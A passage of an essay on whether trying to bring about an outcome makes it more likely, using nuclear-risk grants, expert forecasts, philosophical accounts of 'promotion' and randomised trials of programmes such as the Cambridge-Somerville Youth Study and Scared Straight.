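# Does trying to bring about an outcome make it more likely, and when is that a reason to act?

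## The argument from trying to succeeding

People who work towards an outcome usually assume that their work makes the outcome more likely. Charities that fight disease assume this, and so do people who campaign for legislation. Some philosophers and philanthropists assume that working to prevent human extinction makes extinction at least a little less likely. People seldom state the assumption as an argument because it seems natural, but the argument has several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

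Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes grants to twenty organisations. Their projects include a programme for new nuclear-security professionals, simulation platforms for testing ways to de-escalate a crisis, and workshops to improve news coverage. Imagine a donor who looks at a list like this and reasons that, because all of this work aims to prevent nuclear war, it must make nuclear war at least slightly less likely, and that they should therefore pay for it.

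With the missing premise filled in, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Attempts at an outcome, taken together, make it more likely (the average claim).
2. So this particular attempt makes the outcome more likely (the specific claim).
3. So there is sufficient reason to make this attempt (the action claim).

An attempt here is an action someone takes in order to bring about an outcome, whether or not it makes the outcome more likely. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than some stated alternative would, though philosophers disagree about how to make this precise. The donor knows the work is an attempt at peace and wants to conclude that it promotes peace.

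By saying "at least slightly," the donor is cautious about the size of the effect but still claims to know its direction, which may be the hardest thing to know.

### How each step can fail

The fact that people are trying to bring about an outcome does not imply that trying makes it more likely on average. For centuries physicians bled their patients to cure them, and the practice mostly did harm. We need evidence to know how often whole classes of well-meant effort mostly do harm.

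Even if trying to bring about an outcome makes it more likely on average, a particular attempt can make it less likely. Suppose ten grants all aim to prevent nuclear war. Nine each lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by 0.4. The grants lower the probability by an average of 0.05 points each, but the donor who happens to fund the tenth makes war more likely.

Nuclear policy has plausible candidates for the tenth grant. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that cutting stockpiles can raise the probability of war, because a country with fewer weapons has less capacity to retaliate, which makes a first strike against it more attractive. Specialists also disagree about whether some policies raise or lower the risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110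 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, whether ending the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Of the experts, 64% thought it would lower the risk, 28% saw no effect, and 8% thought it would raise the risk. Among superforecasters, 11% expected a rise. Those who expected a rise argued that the change would slow the American response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible.

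The same researchers listed 23 policies that people have suggested for reducing nuclear risk. The list includes both a smaller and a larger role for American nuclear weapons of under 50 kilotons. Advocates of either policy can sincerely aim at preventing war, but it is hard to see how both policies could lower the risk.

The action claim can fail even when the specific claim is true, because money and time have other uses. The median expert thought that the risk would fall by 10% if all nuclear-armed states ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. 41% of experts placed ratification among the three policies they would most like to see happen, but only 28% placed it among the three they would most like to fund, perhaps because money seemed unlikely to achieve much. The median forecast of the chance of ratification rose only from 6.5% to 10% if $500 million were spent on it.

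Knowing that a policy would help does not settle whether to fund it, as a rough calculation shows. Respondents most favoured a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, expected the network to cut that by a quarter, and thought that $500 million would raise the probability of getting the network from 15% to 25%. Multiplying these (5% × 25% × 10 points) gives a reduction of about 0.125 percentage points. Williams and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within five years, so the money would avert at least 12,500 deaths in expectation, at no more than $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians were lower: 1% for the catastrophe, 15% for the cut, and 8 points for the effect of the money. On those figures the reduction is 0.012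 points, and the upper bound on cost is over $400,000 per death averted. Multiplying medians is crude, since the median answers to different questions come from different people. Still, the money reduces the risk in both calculations, while the cost per death averted differs by a factor of ten. A donor with a good alternative at $100,000 per death averted could reasonably fund the network on the experts' estimates and decline on the superforecasters'.

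### Probability and the baseline

In these arguments, "probability" can mean a chance, which is a feature of the world, such as the tendency of a uranium atom to decay within the hour. It can also mean the degree of confidence that is reasonable given someone's evidence. Statements about the probability of nuclear war mostly use the second meaning, since nobody has a long run of similar worlds in which to count wars. The two can differ. If a donor's evidence is misleading, a grant may give the donor good reason to worry less about war even though it raises the chance of war.

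Forecasts of this kind are also difficult to check. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 79 security specialists gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack came, but that does not refute the forecast, because events with a probability of 20% fail to happen four times out of five.

Every claim that an action raises or lowers a probability also needs a baseline, the alternative with which the action is compared. In the calculation above, the baseline was the network's prospects without the $500 million. If another foundation would have paid the whole sum anyway, the donor's grant makes no difference to the network, and its effect is whatever the other foundation does with the money it saves. The baseline that matters for a decision is often something other than doing nothing, although doing nothing is the most common one. For example,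 a grant can make war less likely than leaving the money in the bank would, but more likely than spending it on a better project would.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases, called the reference class, before considering the particulars of any one case. The choice of reference class can change the rate a good deal. No state used nuclear weapons in war in any of the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, but if the count starts in 1945, the rate is one year in 81. Counting acute crises between nuclear-armed states instead of years gives a much smaller class, but perhaps one closer to the situation that people fear. A base rate of zero in a short record doesn't mean that the probability is zero.

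Attempts belong to reference classes too, and the donor's reasoning is especially weak here. The claim about averages sounds plausible because people think of a very wide class, everything people do on purpose, from boiling eggs to building bridges. The grant also belongs to narrower classes, such as efforts by private foundations to prevent wars, or workshops for journalists on nuclear weapons. The average over the wide class can be good even if the narrow ones have a poor average or no record at all.

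The same problem is more acute for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Friederich discusses, sees such risks in nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence not aligned with human aims. No existential catastrophe has happened, so there is no record of near-identical cases in which some people tried to prevent one and others did not. We also cannot simply use figures from smaller disasters. A war that killed ten million people would be the deadliest since the Second World War, but it would kill little more than a thousandth of the world's population, and a measure that prevents such a war may do little to prevent one that could end civilisation.

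### What accompanies an outcome and what brings it about

Even if someone had a record to test the average claim against, checking how often the outcome followed an attempt can give the wrong answer, even about whether trying makes the outcome more or less likely.

Fire services, for example, send more engines to worse fires, so damage tends to be greater where more engines came, even though engines reduce damage. In a hypothetical town with 100 small fires and 100 large ones, the dispatcher sends many engines to 90 of the large fires and 10 of the small ones, and few engines to the rest. The table gives invented figures for the share of buildings lost.

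| | Few engines | Many engines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small fires | 4% | 2% |
| Large fires | 60% | 40% |
| All fires, with engines sent as the dispatcher chose | 9.6% | 36.2% |
| All fires, if every fire got the same response | 32% | 21% |

For a fire of either size, more engines mean fewer lost buildings. Yet losses are 36.2% for fires that got many engines and 9.6% for those that got few, because the fires that got many engines were mostly large to begin with. Someone who compared only these two figures might conclude that engines increase losses.

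Two different quantities are in play. Write O for the outcome (here, losing the building) and A for the action (sending many engines). P(O given A) is the probability of the outcome among the cases in which the action was taken, which is 36.2%. P(O if A is done) is the probability that the outcome would have if someone took the action across all the cases, which is 21%. If s stands for the size of the fire, and size is the only thing that affects both the dispatcher's choice and the damage, then:

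P(O given A) = the sum over s of P(s given A) × P(O given A and s)

P(O if A is done) = the sum over s of P(s) × P(O given A and s)

The formulas differ only in their weights. The upper one weights large fires by their share of the fires that got many engines (90%), and the lower one by their share of all fires (50%). Fire size is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. If the dispatcher had tossed a coin to decide whether to send many engines to each fire, size would not have influenced the decision, and the two quantities would have been equal apart from chance variation.

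The donor needs the lower quantity. Friederich draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models to describe an attempt to shape the future as an intervention on a variable in the present, in the hope that it will change other variables and, through them, the one that matters. Setting a variable to a certain value is different from learning that it has that value.

Confounding can make efforts to reduce nuclear risk look less effective or more effective than they are. If foundations give more when war looks close, giving will be highest in dangerous years, and useful work may look useless or even harmful. With arms control, the bias can run the other way. A treaty between the United States and Russia should lower our estimate of the risk for two reasons: it might limit the weapons available, and the agreement suggests that relations have improved. Only the limits are an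 effect of the treaty. The better relations may have come first and led to both the treaty and the peace.

Williams and colleagues used this example in their instructions to respondents. When they asked about policies in the summer of 2024, they told people to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world, so the question was about P(O if A is done). In the spring they had asked how people's forecasts would change on learning that various events would occur by 2030, which comes closer to P(O given A). One of the events was a summit between adversaries. The median answer was no change, but those who did expect a change disagreed about its direction. This may be partly because a summit could calm a crisis but, like a fire engine, could also be a sign of one.

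### Why the argument is attractive

Still, the donor is not foolish, because in daily life aiming at something is usually a good way to get it. People who try to catch a train or learn Spanish are more likely to succeed than people who don't try. Someone who doubted every attempt until a trial showed that it worked couldn't carry out even simple daily tasks.

One argument for expecting trying to lead to success is that people choose means they believe will work. If their beliefs track the truth even weakly, the actions they choose will be better than actions picked at random. This is correct, but a donor is comparing an action with doing nothing, and an action picked at random may be worse than doing nothing. Suppose that of 100 ways to interfere in a delicate situation, 30 help and 70 harm, each by the same amount. Someone who picks a helpful one 40% of the time does better than the 30%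 expected by chance, but still makes things worse on average.

Everyday attempts must therefore be trustworthy because of something more than their aim. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) names two conditions under which people can rely on their intuitive comparisons of actions: they understand well the mechanisms that determine the consequences, and they have a record of consistent success in similar situations. Catching a train meets both, since the traveller knows how timetables work and has caught trains before. The traveller also finds out within the hour whether the plan worked, and can make a better one next time.

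The nuclear donor is in a worse position because there is almost no feedback. A war that the grant prevented looks just like a war that was never going to happen. Some of the mechanisms are still reasonably clear. For example, a leader who can telephone an adversary can correct a false alarm. Expert judgement only partly makes up for the lack of feedback, since most of the evidence that some forecasters reliably beat chance comes from questions about the next one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

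Funders in the field look beyond an applicant's aim. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), issued for a consortium of foundations that fund work on nuclear dangers, requires applicants to present "a clear, plausible link between proposed activities and lower risk outcomes". An applicant who meets that requirement has begun to argue for the specific claim from how the project would work, and no longer needs to rely on the average success of people who try.

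## What it means to promote an outcome

Philosophers have studied promotion closely only since about 2006, mostly because they needed the idea for theories of reasons. Many such theories name the outcomes that people have reason to bring about, such as the satisfaction of their own desires. Naming the outcomes doesn't settle what anyone should do, because most actions only affect the chances of an outcome. Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019) describes a raffle with 500 tickets and a bicycle as the prize. Rhys wants the bicycle, so he has a reason to buy all the tickets and, as far as the bicycle is concerned, no reason to buy none. He also has some reason to buy 50. Explaining why requires a relation between actions and outcomes that comes in degrees, which philosophers call promotion. People have a reason to do an action if it promotes an outcome they have reason to bring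 about, and the more it promotes the outcome, the stronger the reason.

The obvious proposal is that to promote an outcome is to raise its probability. Raising needs a comparison, so the proposal has this general form:

Action A promotes outcome D if and only if p(D|A) > X.

Here p(D|A) is the probability D would have if the agent did A (in the fire example, P(O if A is done)), and X is the baseline. The philosophers disagree mainly about what X should be.

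Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), proposed that an action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Stephen Finlay, in *The Reasons that Matter* (2006), compared the action with whatever would have happened if the agent had not done it. The two comparisons are often the same, since people who don't turn on the television to watch a match usually just go on sitting there. They differ for a donor who would otherwise have given the money to a different peace charity. On Schroeder's account, the donor's grant promotes peace if it makes peace more likely than doing nothing would, but on Finlay's it must make peace more likely than a grant to the other charity would.

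### Trouble with buttons

Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, test both accounts on small invented cases. In one, Debbie has three buttons. Pushing either A or B would be certain to satisfy a particular desire of hers, and pushing C would be certain not to. She pushes A but would otherwise have pushed B, so the probability that she gets what she wants is 1 either way. On Finlay's account she has not promoted her desire, even though pushing A guaranteed its satisfaction.

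A defender of Finlay might accept this, since Debbie would have lost nothing by leaving A alone. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that she has more reason to push A than to push C, so she must have some reason to push A, and on the usual view she can have one only if pushing A promotes something she wants. This reply has a gap because, as Elson points out in discussing a related account, Debbie might have a reason against pushing C and no reason either way about A, and A would still be the better choice. That position is consistent, though Elson finds it implausible for a button that delivers exactly what she wants.

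Against Schroeder, they describe Julie, who has a single button that will satisfy her desire. Unknown to her, a man called Black will satisfy it if she doesn't push the button. She pushes it, so Black never acts. Because doing nothing would also have led to the outcome, Schroeder's account implies that Julie did not promote it. In another case, Black has arranged things so that Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing. Austin plainly has a reason to do nothing, and an officer who receives a doubtful missile warning may have a very strong one. But on Schroeder's account nobody could ever have this kind of reason to do nothing, because doing nothing can't make an outcome more likely than doing nothing does.

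Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline. If promoting an outcome means doing better than a baseline, there can never be a reason to stay at that baseline, wherever it is set.

Austin's case seems decisive against Schroeder's wording, but Julie's is less clear. Someone who feels that Julie promoted her desire may be judging who brought the outcome about, which is a different question from the one a person faces when deciding what to do. A donor whose grant merely replaces another foundation's money is in Julie's position.

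### Intrinsic probability and fit

Finlay and Schroeder both compare what the agent did with some other course of events. Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, thinks this is their mistake. He instead compares the probability of the outcome after the action with its probability before. Before Debbie acted, there was some chance, however small, that she would push C, so the probability that she would get what she wanted was below 1. By pushing A, she raised it to 1.

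This is harder to say about Julie because, with Black standing by, her desire seems certain to be satisfied from the start. Coates's baseline is therefore the outcome's "antecedent intrinsic likelihood", which leaves out external interference. The intrinsic probability that a fair die shows a three is one in six. Coates holds that it would still be one in six if God always kept the die rolling until it showed a three, because God's involvement isn't part of the nature of the roll. Likewise, Black's plans don't affect the intrinsic probability that Julie gets what she wants.

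A short proof shows how much work the word "intrinsic" has to do. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, describes Debbie's case by three conditions: D is certain if she does A, D is certain if she does B, and she is certain to do B if she does not do A. It follows that p(D|not A) = 1. Then:

p(D) = p(D|A) × p(A) + p(D|not A) × p(not A) = p(A) + (1 − p(A)) = 1

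The outcome was certain before she moved, so nothing she did could have raised its probability. Coates allowed button C some small probability, but on Sharadin's conditions it has none. Finlay's account fails here because both probabilities he compares equal 1. Schroeder's fails in any case of this form in which A consists of doing nothing. A plain before-and-after comparison fails too, so Coates has to rely on his distinction.

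Sharadin grants him the distinction for the sake of argument and looks for outcomes whose intrinsic probability is zero. Suppose a woman wants to live for ever, and someone offers her a pill that will give her another thousand years. The pill leaves her chance of living for ever at zero. Sharadin thinks she still has a reason to take it, because it promotes her desire. He concludes that raising the probability of an outcome is only one way of promoting it. Another is to make the world fit the desire better, as when someone who wants six bars of chocolate goes from three bars to four.

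An action can also promote an outcome without improving the fit. A man who fills his tank in order to drive to the State Fair has not yet made the world any more like one in which he is at the fair. So on Sharadin's final account, an action promotes an outcome if it improves the fit or raises the probability. Some actions raise the probability but worsen the fit. If Julie has five bars and wants six, she could trade four of them for a bet that slightly raises her chance of winning five more. She will probably end up with one bar. Sharadin accepts that the bet promotes her desire in one respect and sets it back in another.

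Elson answers that people who want to live for ever nearly always want to live longer as well, and that this second, achievable desire explains the reason to take the pill. Testing the idea of fit therefore requires a case with no such second desire. He imagines that he is in Montreal and wants to drive across Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific. The world has run out of fuel, and he has just enough to reach Saskatchewan. Saskatchewan is much nearer the Pacific, but he has no reason to go there.

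For an outcome such as avoiding nuclear war, the drive to Saskatchewan seems the better guide. Holding more peace conferences makes the world resemble a peaceful one in one respect, but that is worth little if war remains just as likely.

### Elson's baseline and the raffle

Elson's own account, Minimal Probabilism, uses the lowest possible baseline. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than at least one other action the agent is able to take at that moment would. Every option except the worst therefore promotes the outcome. If Debbie is able to push C, then pushing A promotes her desire, however unlikely she was to push C. If C is locked in a glass case, she gets what she wants whatever she does, and Elson accepts that she then promotes nothing.

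Debbie's own inclinations no longer matter, which Elson counts as the main advantage. Suppose Rhys can buy ten raffle tickets, one or none. If the baseline is his probability of winning beforehand, buying one ticket promotes his winning if he was likely to buy none, but not if he was likely to buy ten. It would be strange if his reason for buying one ticket depended on how many he was inclined to buy.

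Suppose Rhys can buy any number of tickets. If he buys n of the 500, his chance of winning is n/500, so 20 tickets give him a 4% chance. Whether buying 20 tickets promotes his winning depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Chance to beat | Purchases that promote winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | 0% | 1 ticket or more |
| What Rhys would otherwise have done, if that was to buy 50 tickets | 10% | 51 or more |
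| The probability beforehand, if he was going to buy 30 tickets on average | 6% | 31 or more |
| The average over everything he could do | 50% | 251 or more |
| The worst thing he could do | 0% | 1 or more |

Elson knows of nobody who defends using the average over all the options as the baseline. The raffle shows why, since even buying 250 tickets would not promote winning on that baseline. Coates's baseline is hard to put in the table because the draw gives each ticket an intrinsic chance of one in 500 but doesn't fix an intrinsic chance that Rhys will win before he has bought any tickets. If that chance is zero because he has no tickets, Coates's baseline gives the same result as the baseline of doing nothing.

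In the raffle, doing nothing is also the worst that Rhys can do, so Elson agrees with Schroeder about every purchase. They disagree when some option is worse than doing nothing. In another of Elson's examples, a man has $10,000 and wants $20,000 in ten years. His chance of succeeding is 0.7 if he invests the money, 0.3 if he puts it in a savings account, 0.1 if he does nothing, 0.05 if he gives half of it to charity and 0.01 if he gives it all away. On Minimal Probabilism, giving half of it away promotes his doubling his money, because giving it all away would leave him with a lower chance.

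Elson accepts this. He says the man has a weak reason to give half, which it would normally be misleading to mention, and also a reason not to. Elson defends this by saying that the man could plead in mitigation that at least he hadn't given away everything. But donors want much more than this from a grant. One that makes nuclear war more likely than doing nothing would still "promote peace" in Elson's sense if the donor could have funded something even worse.

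Which purchases count as promotion depends on which of the five baselines is used, but 30 tickets give Rhys a better chance than 20 on any of them. Elson thinks that, where only one outcome matters, ranking the options by probability already settles what there is most reason to do. Philosophers called contrastivists go further and give up on a fixed baseline, so they can say only that one action *rather than* another promotes an outcome. Elson objects that this leaves no plain answer to whether Debbie promoted her desire. People choosing between grants don't need that answer, as long as they say what they are comparing each grant with.

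### Kutach's promotion experiment

So far the probabilities have come with the examples. Raffles supply them and world politics doesn't, so it helps to ask what observations could reveal that one thing promotes another. The philosopher of physics Douglas Kutach has proposed an experiment as the answer. As the Oxford handout *The empirical content of promotion* reports it from one of his books, the experiment tests whether events of kind C are useful for bringing about an event of kind E:

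1. Find or create an enormous number of separate situations in which C occurs, picked at random from the various ways in which C can occur.
2. Do the same for situations in which C does not occur.
3. Observe in each case whether E happens.
4. Work out the fraction of cases with C in which E happens, f(E with C), and the corresponding fraction without C, f(E without C).
5. Subtract: O = f(E with C) − f(E without C).

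If O is positive, C promotes E, and the size of O is the degree to which it does so. A splash reliably occurs when someone throws a rock into a calm lake and reliably doesn't when nobody does, so O is close to 1. For buying 20 raffle tickets rather than none, O would be about 0.04.

Before running the experiment, we have to decide which situations to draw from and what to count as the absence of C. An example in the handout, adapted from one of Kutach's, shows that the first choice can change the result. Suppose that voodoo dolls work, but only if their wax contains slightly heavier quarks than any found on Earth. Abusing a doll then promotes the death of an enemy if we draw from all possible dolls, but not if we draw only from dolls that people on Earth could get.

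*The empirical content of promotion* gives a more realistic example, a college with two departments. English admits 20% of the men who apply and 25% of the women, and philosophy admits 8% of the men and 9% of the women. Yet the college as a whole admits 14% of men and only 9.6% of women. As with the fires, the mix explains the reversal. Half the men apply to English, which is easier to get into, but under 4% of the women do. Being a woman promotes admission if the experiment fixes the department and varies the applicant's sex. If the experiment instead fixes the sex and draws the department at random from the choices that applicants of that sex make, women do worse. Kutach thinks that there are two kinds of promotion here and that both results are correct.

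The experiment therefore defines promotion for a kind of event over a range of situations. O already contains an average, so it can be positive even if C prevented E in some cases. Anyone applying the result to a particular grant again has to choose a reference class for that grant, and O could be positive for one class and negative for another.

Nobody can run the experiment on the survival of humanity, since there is only one Earth to observe. The same handout illustrates the difficulty by supposing that a comet will in fact destroy the Earth in 2050. People build a warning system and rockets to deflect comets, which leave only a tiny probability of an impact, but the comet hits anyway. Judged by the only observed case, the rockets were useless. Kutach allows that people may still believe such measures promote survival if they understand well enough why the frequencies and the probabilities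 differed. Their belief would then rest on knowledge of comets and rockets rather than on a record of successes.

### Two senses of "promote"

Outside philosophy, people also use "promote" more loosely, saying that a foundation "promotes peace" when peace is its aim, without having measured its effects. Sharadin writes that an activist who calls for stricter pollution controls promotes environmental responsibility even if her pleas make it less likely overall. He explains this by fit, since a world in which more people call for responsibility is more like the one she wants. A simpler explanation is that "promotes" here means "campaigns for", which is a kind of trying.

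If promoting an outcome means raising its probability, then promoting an outcome makes it more likely by definition. But this is useless as a guide, because nobody can learn from it which actions promote which outcomes. A physician who bled his patients could have agreed with it and gone on bleeding them. If promoting an outcome instead means attempting to bring it about, then the statement that promoting an outcome makes it more likely is a claim about the world that could be false and needs evidence.

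The trouble starts when an argument uses both senses:

1. Promoting an outcome makes it more likely.
2. These workshops promote peace.
3. So these workshops make peace more likely.

If "promote" means raising a probability, the first premise is certain, but the second restates the conclusion, so nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept it. If "promote" means attempting to bring about an outcome, the second premise is easy to check from the organisers' own description of their work, but the first becomes the claim that attempts make their outcomes more likely. That claim is at least as strong as the average claim, and the conclusion follows only if it holds for every attempt, or for these workshops in particular. The argument is persuasive because readers naturally take each premise in the sense that makes it obviously true, but the conclusion doesn't follow when the premises use "promote"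 in different senses.

Writers can avoid this confusion by stating exactly what they mean. "These workshops aim at peace" and "these workshops make war less likely than giving the money to the Red Cross would" are both clear statements, and the first plainly doesn't prove the second. Naming the alternative also keeps writers from treating "better than the worst thing we could have funded" as if it meant "better than nothing".

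The word "probability" can also shift in meaning. In *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), Behrends and DiPaolo argue that defenders of probabilistic accounts have not properly explained which probabilities they mean, and they find all three interpretations they examine unsatisfactory. One problem is that under determinism the state of the world fixes everything that will happen, so every chance is 0 or 1 and no action ever raises the chance of anything. Using the agent's own confidence instead would avoid this, but it would make promotion far too easy. People seldom try a method they believe to be useless, so almost every sincere attempt would promote its aim, including attempts to cure disease by bloodletting. Someone deciding what to fund needs the probability that the evidence supports, which can fall even as the applicant becomes more confident.

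### From some reason to sufficient reason

If an action raises the probability of a good outcome, that is a reason to do it, but only what philosophers call a contributory reason, one consideration to weigh with others. Elson distinguishes these reasons from verdicts about what a person ought to do on balance, and his defence of the view that reasons are easy to come by depends on this distinction.

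Cost is the simplest thing that can defeat a contributory reason. Suppose the bicycle is worth £400 to Rhys and each ticket costs £2. Each ticket raises his chance of winning by one in 500, which is worth 80p to him. He shouldn't buy any tickets, even though each one would promote his winning, because each costs more than it is worth to him.

A better alternative can also defeat a reason to act. The man who wants to double his $10,000 triples his chance by opening a savings account instead of doing nothing. If doubling the money is all that matters, he still shouldn't open the account, because investing it would give him a 0.7 chance.

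Whether an action is right also depends on its other effects. Elson adds to the example that the man very strongly wants to donate something to his old college and doesn't care how much. Giving half his money or all of it would achieve this, but giving half leaves him a better chance of doubling what he started with. So he ought to give half, even though doing nothing would make the doubling more likely. An action that lowers the probability of a good outcome can therefore still be right, and by the same reasoning one that raises the probability can be wrong.

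These considerations fit into one comparison. Let B be some other action that is available, v the value of the outcome, e the value of A's other effects minus those of B, and c the extra cost of A. If the person choosing goes by expected value, A is better than B when

[p(D|A) − p(D|B)] × v + e > c

On this approach, there is sufficient reason to do A only if no available alternative is better. Showing that A promotes D shows only that the difference in square brackets is positive for one particular B, such as doing nothing. It doesn't establish how large the difference, e or c is, or how A compares with any other B.

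When v is large enough, a small positive difference can outweigh almost any ordinary sacrifice, so even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction can seem worthwhile. But v also multiplies a negative difference. Lowering the probability of eight billion deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and raising it by the same amount loses 8,000.

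## How often well-meant efforts help, fail or do harm

Trying to bring about an outcome may make it more likely on average in some fields and not in others. Trying plainly helps when people boil eggs, but it is much less obvious that it helps when they try to keep children out of crime. Researchers have run experiments on many social programmes of this kind, and these are a better guide than intuition.

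### When aiming works

The traveller catching a train met DiGiovanni's two conditions by understanding the mechanism and having a record of success in similar cases. The traveller also saw the result soon and could correct mistakes, which can make up for much ignorance. For example, people baked good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

They could do this because feedback gets rid of methods that fail. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 ways to interfere in a delicate situation help and 70 harm. Suppose people start by using all of them, and each year they give up 40% of the remaining harmful methods and, by mistake, 10% of the remaining helpful ones. After three years about 22 helpful and 15 harmful methods are left, and after five years about 18 and 5. Someone who then picks one of the remaining methods at random has a better than three in four chance of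 picking a helpful one, even without understanding how any of them works. Most everyday methods have gone through far more than five rounds of this, which is probably why the average claim seems so obvious.

This depends on people giving up harmful methods faster than helpful ones. If they can't see the results, they will presumably give up both at the same rate, and the share of helpful methods will stay at 30% however long they go on. They can also see the results and misread them. Physicians who bled their patients saw plenty of recoveries, since many illnesses pass on their own, but they couldn't see how the same patients would have fared without the bleeding.

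A randomised trial supplies this comparison. Chance decides who gets a programme and who goes into a control group, as with the dispatcher's coin, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the programme caused the difference. The baseline is whatever the control group gets, which is often only the usual services.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

One of the earliest trials of a social programme had results that are among the most discouraging. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, founded it in 1935 to test whether steady friendship with an adult could keep boys from becoming criminals. He had read that 80% of the men in one study of a Massachusetts reformatory had offended again, and he was sceptical of the methods of his day. He insisted that the staff keep detailed records.

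Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Cohort Profile*. Psychologists rated 650 boys from working-class districts of two Massachusetts cities on 142 variables, including health, intelligence, aggressiveness and home life, and sorted them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the programme. From 1939 to 1945, paid counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. They stayed in the programme for five and a half years on average, while the control boys got no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop some pairs in 1942, leaving 253.

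At first the programme seemed to have had no effect. By 1948, 96 of the treated boys and 92 of the controls in the original 325 pairs had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 controls in the remaining pairs had a conviction for a serious crime, but the controls had more convictions in total (344 against 315). Chance could easily explain all these differences.

Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced the men again in the 1970s, when most were in their forties. In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981), she counted a man as having an undesirable outcome if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This was true of 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from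 roughly 2 to 18 points. The treated men also had less prestigious jobs and more stress-related illness.

Many of the men thought the programme had helped them, but the comparison with the control group indicated harm, as McCord (1978) reported in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*. A counsellor who relied on what the boys said would have had years of regular feedback and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, much like the physicians with their recovering patients.

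The evidence of harm has weaknesses. Some boys were assigned to a group without a coin toss, eight because they joined after the programme had begun and 40 because they were put in the same group as a brother. According to Welsh and colleagues, the criminologist Gottfredson later compared the two groups as they were before the programme and found small differences that favoured the controls on 19 of 20 variables. For example, 31% of the treated boys had an absent father, compared with 23% of the controls. The counsellors may therefore not have caused all of the ten-point gap.

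A later follow-up also failed to confirm part of the harm. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, looked for death records 72 years after the programme ended and could account for all but 18 of the 506 men. Among the 235 pairs with both men traced, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died. The treated men's risk of death was 1.05 times the controls', with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.11, so the researchers concluded that the excess of early deaths McCord had found did not persist into old age. This is weak reassurance, because nearly everyone in both groups has died by the time the survivors are around 90, and a programme that shortened lives by a few years would hardly change the total. Deaths before the age of 40 are more informative, but there were few of them. The relative risk was 1.15, with an interval from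 0.55 to 2.43, so the programme could have almost halved early deaths or more than doubled them.

McCord at first suspected that the programme had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them. She later blamed the summer camps, to which the counsellors had sent almost half of the treated boys. At camp the boys spent a lot of unsupervised time together, in which they could boast about breaking rules and encourage each other to do it again, a process criminologists call deviancy training. The harm seemed to be concentrated among boys who had gone to camp, but the counsellors chose who went, and they may have chosen the boys who were already in most trouble. We can therefore learn something from the coin toss about the effect of the whole programme, but not which part was responsible.

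### Prison visits, therapy and summer jobs

Harm is easier to establish when several trials agree. "Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, into a prison, where inmates describe life there in frightening terms. The plausible theory behind them is that young people who have seen what prison is like will try harder to stay out of it.

In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) combined nine American experiments with 946 participants aged 14 to 20, and concluded that such programmes do more harm than doing nothing. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical and social research, published another version, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues,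 2022), in which the reviewers checked whether the weakest studies were responsible for the result. They used an odds ratio, where a figure above 1 means more offending among those who went on the prison visits. The ratio was 1.47 without a study that had randomised badly, 1.96 without a study that had lost track of many participants, and 1.68 without either. If 40% of the control group offended, an odds ratio of 1.68 would mean that about 53% of the visitors did, and its 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.58 would mean between 42% and 63%. The size of the harm is therefore very uncertain, but the estimate still showed harm whichever of the weak studies the reviewers removed.

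McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, gave more examples of harm, from crime prevention programmes that were well designed and well run. She argued that social programmes should be treated as serious interventions "with possibly toxic effects". Because she chose her examples for the harm they had done, they show that well-run programmes can backfire but not how often this happens.

Someone with the opposite aim could choose very encouraging examples. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years* reports a trial that randomly assigned 999 high-risk men in Liberia to eight weeks of therapy, $200 in cash, both, or neither. Ten years later, the men who had received therapy, with or without cash, were about half as likely as those who got neither to engage in various antisocial behaviours, such as robbery, drug selling and street fighting. The effect was most robust for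 therapy with cash, and it was far larger than experts had predicted.

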